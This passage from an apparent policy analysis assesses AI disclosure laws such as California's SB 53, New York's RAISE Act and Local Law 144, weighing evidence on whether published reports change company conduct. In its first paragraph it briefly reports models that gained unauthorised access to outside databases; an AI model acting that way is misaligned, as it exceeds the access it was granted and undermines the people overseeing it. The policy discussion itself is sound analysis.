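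The two arguments depend on different evidence. Bailey's would be stronger if a state had enforced a published commitment, but California's attorney general would not even confirm an investigation into the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. The Carnegie argument would be stronger if the law had revealed dangers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But the Hugging Face breach did not become known through SB 53. The state may have learned a good deal more from the confidential summaries of internal risk, but outsiders can't read them.

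Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also list basic choices that will shape how the law works, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Their report is a guide for the people implementing the law and doesn't count how many companies complied. It is also not an outside assessment, because Singer and Cuéllar both worked on the California Report that proposed this approach. Since finishing work on the new report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports.

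California is already considering stricter rules. In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The order came two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, so the breach probably did more to prompt it than companies' filings under the law.

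### Evidence that conduct has changed

The studies differ in which of the three failures they could detect:

| Evidence | Whether companies published | Whether it was true and useful | Whether conduct changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | Counts what was visible, without knowing how many should have published | Usefulness, but not accuracy | One employer's own account |
| State comptroller's review | Only for employers already known to have published | Found possible faults in the audits | No |
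| Wan and colleagues | Yes, for 13 companies | Level of detail, but not accuracy | No |
| Grades for safety frameworks | Only for frameworks already published | Quality of the promises, but not whether companies kept them | No |
| Singer, Ziosi and colleagues | No | No | No |

The last column is nearly empty because a change in conduct is hard to attribute to a law. Suppose the average impact ratio at New York employers had risen from 0.75 to 0.85 after 2023. If it had also risen from 0.75 to 0.82 in Chicago, where no such law applied, the law could account for at most 0.03 of the improvement. Nobody can make this comparison for Local Law 144, because employers in other cities don't publish ratios and many in New York keep theirs private.

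Researchers can't measure the effect of frontier model laws by comparing places with and without them, because a developer releases the same model everywhere, usually with one framework for all three states. They would have to look inside the company. An auditor could list every model that a developer tested over two years and count how often the results led it to delay a release or add a safeguard. If ten rounds of tests changed nothing, either all ten models were safe or the tests had no influence on the developer's decisions.

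Research on other disclosure rules gives mixed results. *Null Compliance* reviews work showing that notices and consent help, at best, some people in some circumstances. McDonald and Cranor calculated in 2008 that reading the notices people see online would take hundreds of hours a year. Notices can also backfire. Leibbrandt and List found in 2018 that equal opportunity statements could reduce applications from minority job seekers.

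Checking the information seems to matter more than publishing it. Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and found in 2013 that the auditors often reported false readings. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. But those factories had to meet a legal pollution limit. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio and SB 53 doesn't set a maximum risk, so companies that report honestly have less reason to change.

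### Too weak or too costly

Many critics conclude that disclosure is taking the place of stronger rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called for requiring developers to have reasonable safeguards and to hold back models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also called for agencies that can set and enforce standards, and pointed to New York's RAISE Act as an example to follow. Four months later, New York dropped its ban on releasing such models. Moses adds that developers write most current disclosures themselves and tend to understate the danger.

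Defenders reply that a modest law can be a first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Reason Foundation, which disliked SB 1047, thinks a narrow law gives the state the data it needs while leaving room to experiment, though it says the law's value will depend on how well the state carries it out. Newsom's September order gives some support to the first-step argument. The argument would fail if Congress adopted SB 53's duties nationwide and barred states from going further.

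Others object that the paperwork costs too much for what it achieves. For a commentary on the RAISE Act, an AEI researcher used several leading language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. They are weak evidence because they aren't based on any company's records, but even the highest is modest. At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, or 0.11% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold.

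Legal exposure may be the larger deterrent to publishing, as the New York audits suggest. Lawmakers could encourage publication by protecting companies that publish a bad result and promptly fix the problem, and by raising fines for companies that don't publish. The protection would have to be narrow. If it covered the discrimination itself, rejected applicants would lose the right to sue, and most of them would never find the table of ratios published in return.
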